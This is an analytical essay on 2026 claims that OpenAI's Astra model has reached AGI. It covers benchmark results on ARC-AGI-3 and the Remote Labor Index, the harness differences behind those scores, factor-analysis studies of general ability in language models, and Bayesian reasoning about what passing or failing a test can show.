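Huang had said much the same thing in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to Fortune (2026), he told the podcaster Lex Fridman then that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he left this definition out of his September post. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Astra could create such a company in theory, but that the idea was hypothetical until someone saw it happen. This would also be an odd test of human-level intelligence, since almost nobody has founded a billion-dollar company.

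The Next Web (2026) reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". But the charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Neither wording specifies which people or tasks to use for the comparison.

Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia sells the chips that run Astra and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that nobody was ready for existing AI and that development should slow down. His warning is compatible with Brockman's claim, since someone could believe AGI had arrived and be alarmed by it.

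Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an earlier essay by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had argued that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

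Forrester, a research and consulting company, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he answered Huang with this list instead of the less demanding definition he had helped Hendrycks's group write. The criticism is fair, but Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no evidence holds under any definition.

Forrester concludes that AGI is here but "just barely competent", using a definition it published in August 2025 that requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build tools across domains. However, the first stage of its scale requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is a narrow standard for general intelligence. Forrester also describes Astra as writing its own Python libraries while scoring 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize observed the libraries in a separate experiment where Astra could run code.

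### Tests that Astra had and had not taken

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Several of the older proposals are practical challenges. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The Piaget–MacGyver Room requires it to solve problems with whatever objects it finds in an unfamiliar room. The list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test that requires a robot to earn a university degree.

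For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The evidence on the imitation game is fairly strong. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a model at the same time and then say which was human. People chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a particular persona. Astra would probably do at least as well, but this is an inference from a different model.

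OpenAI's own results for Astra cover more recent tests. Besides its near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. With tools, it scored 57.2 per cent on the expert-level academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each test has its own difficulty and pass mark, so these figures don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer.

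By December 2026, Astra had matched or beaten people on ARC-AGI-3, at least with the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its private reasoning between moves. But it had failed most of the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all its work on the October staff tasks. Astra appears to have no published results on the long-term memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's ten faculties, the full set of Marcus–Brundage tasks or the coffee test.

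The most surprising gap is the lack of a published score for Astra on GDPval, which OpenAI built from economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. EconoTimes pointed out the omission in October. GDPval is the test closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, but Brockman announced AGI without a published score on it.

### Two models on two tests

The table compares Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize and Faisal, and the Remote Labor Index scores from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

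| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 41.3% |

Both models did far better on the games than on the projects, partly because the tasks themselves differ. A game takes a person a few minutes, requires no professional knowledge and shows the effect of every move. The median freelance project took a professional 11.5 hours and required trained skills, and the system may not learn that an animation looks amateurish until a judge rejects it.

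The scoring rules widen the gap. On ARC-AGI-3, a system earns credit for each level it finishes, whereas a freelance project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose that a project has 20 parts, that one bad part is enough for rejection, and that mistakes are independent. Two systems that get individual parts right 92.6 and 95.7 per cent of the time would then complete

0.926²⁰ ≈ 0.21 and 0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.42

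of their projects. These rates are close to Astra's and Fable 5.2's actual scores. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that a modest improvement in reliability could double a model's score on the index. It also shows that a system could fail four projects in five while doing most of the work in each of them well.

Each test also compares the models with a different group of people. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while the average adult would probably score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. Astra may therefore outperform the average adult on both tests, although it is well below the professionals who set the standard for the Remote Labor Index projects. The two results seem to conflict mainly because 100 per cent means something different on each test.

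Comparing the two models with each other is harder. Astra's 2.2-point lead with the Provider Adapter means very little, because ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort and the table shows its best result. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent, less than one point above Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 came out in November, two months after Astra. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week after Fable 5.2, and it scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. Anthropic's table of Remote Labor Index results used the older Astra and reported Fable 5.2's score at high effort. A company has more reason to find the best settings for its own model than for a competitor's.

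The columns also differ in the tools available. Systems on the Remote Labor Index work with professional design and editing software, while ARC Prize gives models no tools in either of its two harnesses. Astra's row therefore describes one model under three different conditions. These differences could explain some of the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, but they are unlikely to explain why both did so much worse on the projects.

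Comparing scores from different harnesses has already misled people about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

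### Whether scores rise and fall together

Two models are too few to show whether tests agree in general. ARC Prize lists scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 for 19 models that it added between July and November 2026. One way to compare the tests is to rank the models on each and calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 130.5 / (19 × 360) ≈ 0.89

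n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A model that is good at the grid puzzles is usually good at the games too. The figure is approximate because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the ARC-AGI-3 results can come from either of the two harnesses.

But even with a correlation of 0.89, models with similar puzzle scores can have very different game scores. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the puzzles and 7.8 per cent on the games. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower on the puzzles, at 91.3 per cent, but far higher on the games, at 97.5 per cent. Argon had the advantage of the Provider Adapter, but it still scored 49.8 per cent on the games with the Standard harness.

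Researchers have looked for the same pattern across many more tests with factor analysis, the method psychologists used to find g in people. It estimates how much of the variation in scores a few common factors can explain. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A model's score on one factor did not fully determine its scores on the others.

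Larger studies found a stronger general factor. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić used a public leaderboard of 1,232 models and a smaller one of 88. A single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for the general factor (g) in people. However, many models on the public leaderboard were adaptations of the same few originals. Related models tend to have similar strengths, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

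Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) then examined 591 models on 12 tests chosen to match categories from CHC theory, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Every test correlated positively with the others, and a general factor again fitted the results. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the models were showing intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill from training.

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to creativity. It tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 67 sets of written tasks, grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation across the domains.

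If all six domains depended equally on this factor, each would have a loading of about 0.9, and any two would correlate at about

0.903 × 0.903 ≈ 0.815

Beaty and colleagues found that the creativity factor correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but was separable from both. They also gave five of the tasks to people, and the most creative person outperformed the best model. Creativity was more general among the models than among the people, so a model's humour was a better guide to its story-writing than a person's would be.

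The 81.5 per cent probably exaggerates how closely individual tests agree. Beaty and colleagues averaged many sets of tasks within each domain before the analysis, which removes much of what is peculiar to each set. Language models also judged the answers on 24 of the benchmarks. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient judges, but if the judges all gave higher marks to a certain style, models that wrote in that style would gain in every domain. The analysis also left out pictures, which earlier models handled much worse than text.

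A smaller study, *CreativityPrism* (Hou and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. As Beaty and colleagues describe it, the study tested 17 models on nine tasks covering divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning. Scores agreed more closely within these areas than between them, which Hou and colleagues took as a sign that creativity may not carry over from one area to another. The two findings are compatible. Human test scores show the same pattern, which CHC theory explains by placing broad abilities below g.

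### What the common factor might be

A general factor among models may reflect how much their developers spent on them. Larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, because the same training data contain jokes, legal arguments and mathematics. If a study includes both small and large models, scores on all the tests will rise together even if no single ability underlies them.

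Suppose that two skills are unrelated except that each improves with the training budget. Measure the budget on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, and let each skill also vary for reasons of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the skills across all models is then

1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

The creativity study implies a correlation between test scores across models, but the correlation would be zero among models with the same budget. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies in a study of five- to fifteen-year-olds, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but studies of language models often include models of very different sizes and from different years.

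There is good evidence that size and training matter. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor score, so size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that score. But size doesn't capture all the effort put into a model, since developers can train a small model for longer or on better data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) used the amount of computation in training instead, and found that general capability rose steadily with it within a family of similar models.

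The factor could still reflect a real general ability that grows with training and raises all the scores, much as children's reasoning improves with age. Training might instead improve many skills side by side, and correlations between finished models can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers could get better evidence by training a model further on one kind of task, such as unfamiliar games, and checking whether it improves at unrelated work. They could also compare models with similar budgets, as IQ tests compare people of similar ages. In one comparison, Beaty and colleagues held the model fixed and found that telling it to be creative raised its creativity scores far more than turning on its reasoning did. Model size can't explain that result, but the result shows how instructions affect creative work, not whether one ability underlies all six domains.

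Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero, memory storage would correlate with nothing, and the general factor would look just as strong without it. A strong factor shows which models tend to be better than others, but not how they compare with people, and the best of them could still be far below human level.

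### What a failure or a pass can support

A claim of general intelligence implies that a system can do many different things, so one clear failure can count heavily against it. A pass is weaker evidence, because a system without general intelligence might also pass. Suppose that someone thinks a system has a 20 per cent chance of being generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If other systems would pass 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because developers have trained them on similar tasks, the chance after a pass is

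0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

The table compares this with a test that such systems rarely pass.

| How often other systems pass | Chance of general intelligence after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 1% |

Failing either kind of test counts heavily against a claim of general intelligence, but passing is strong evidence for it only if other systems seldom pass. ARC Prize's secret games are therefore more informative than published puzzles. Evidence that the games predict performance on very different tasks would strengthen the case for them. Their correlation with ARC-AGI-2 provides little such evidence, because both tests draw on the same core knowledge, use coloured grids and have the same designer.

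Failing a test is strong evidence against general intelligence only if a generally intelligent system would almost certainly pass. That isn't true of the Remote Labor Index if general intelligence only means matching an ordinary adult. If 5 per cent of generally intelligent systems and 2 per cent of others would reach a certain score on the index, falling short of it would lower the chance that a system is generally intelligent from 20 per cent to only about 19.5 per cent. But a score of 21 per cent is strong evidence against the claim that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, at least for the kinds of digital work in the index.

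The test conditions also have to be fair. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to the harness. A failure is more convincing if the system still fails with the memory and tools its developer normally provides, and if people can pass under comparable conditions.

Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games with fixed rules, usually in fewer moves than people need. Huang's claim requires evidence about many other abilities, and the tests of long-term memory would be a good place to start. Almost any adult can describe the plot of a story two days after reading it, so it would be strong evidence against the claim if Astra could not, even with its usual memory features. If it could, critics would lose one of their best objections, but they could still ask whether Astra can learn a job over several months.
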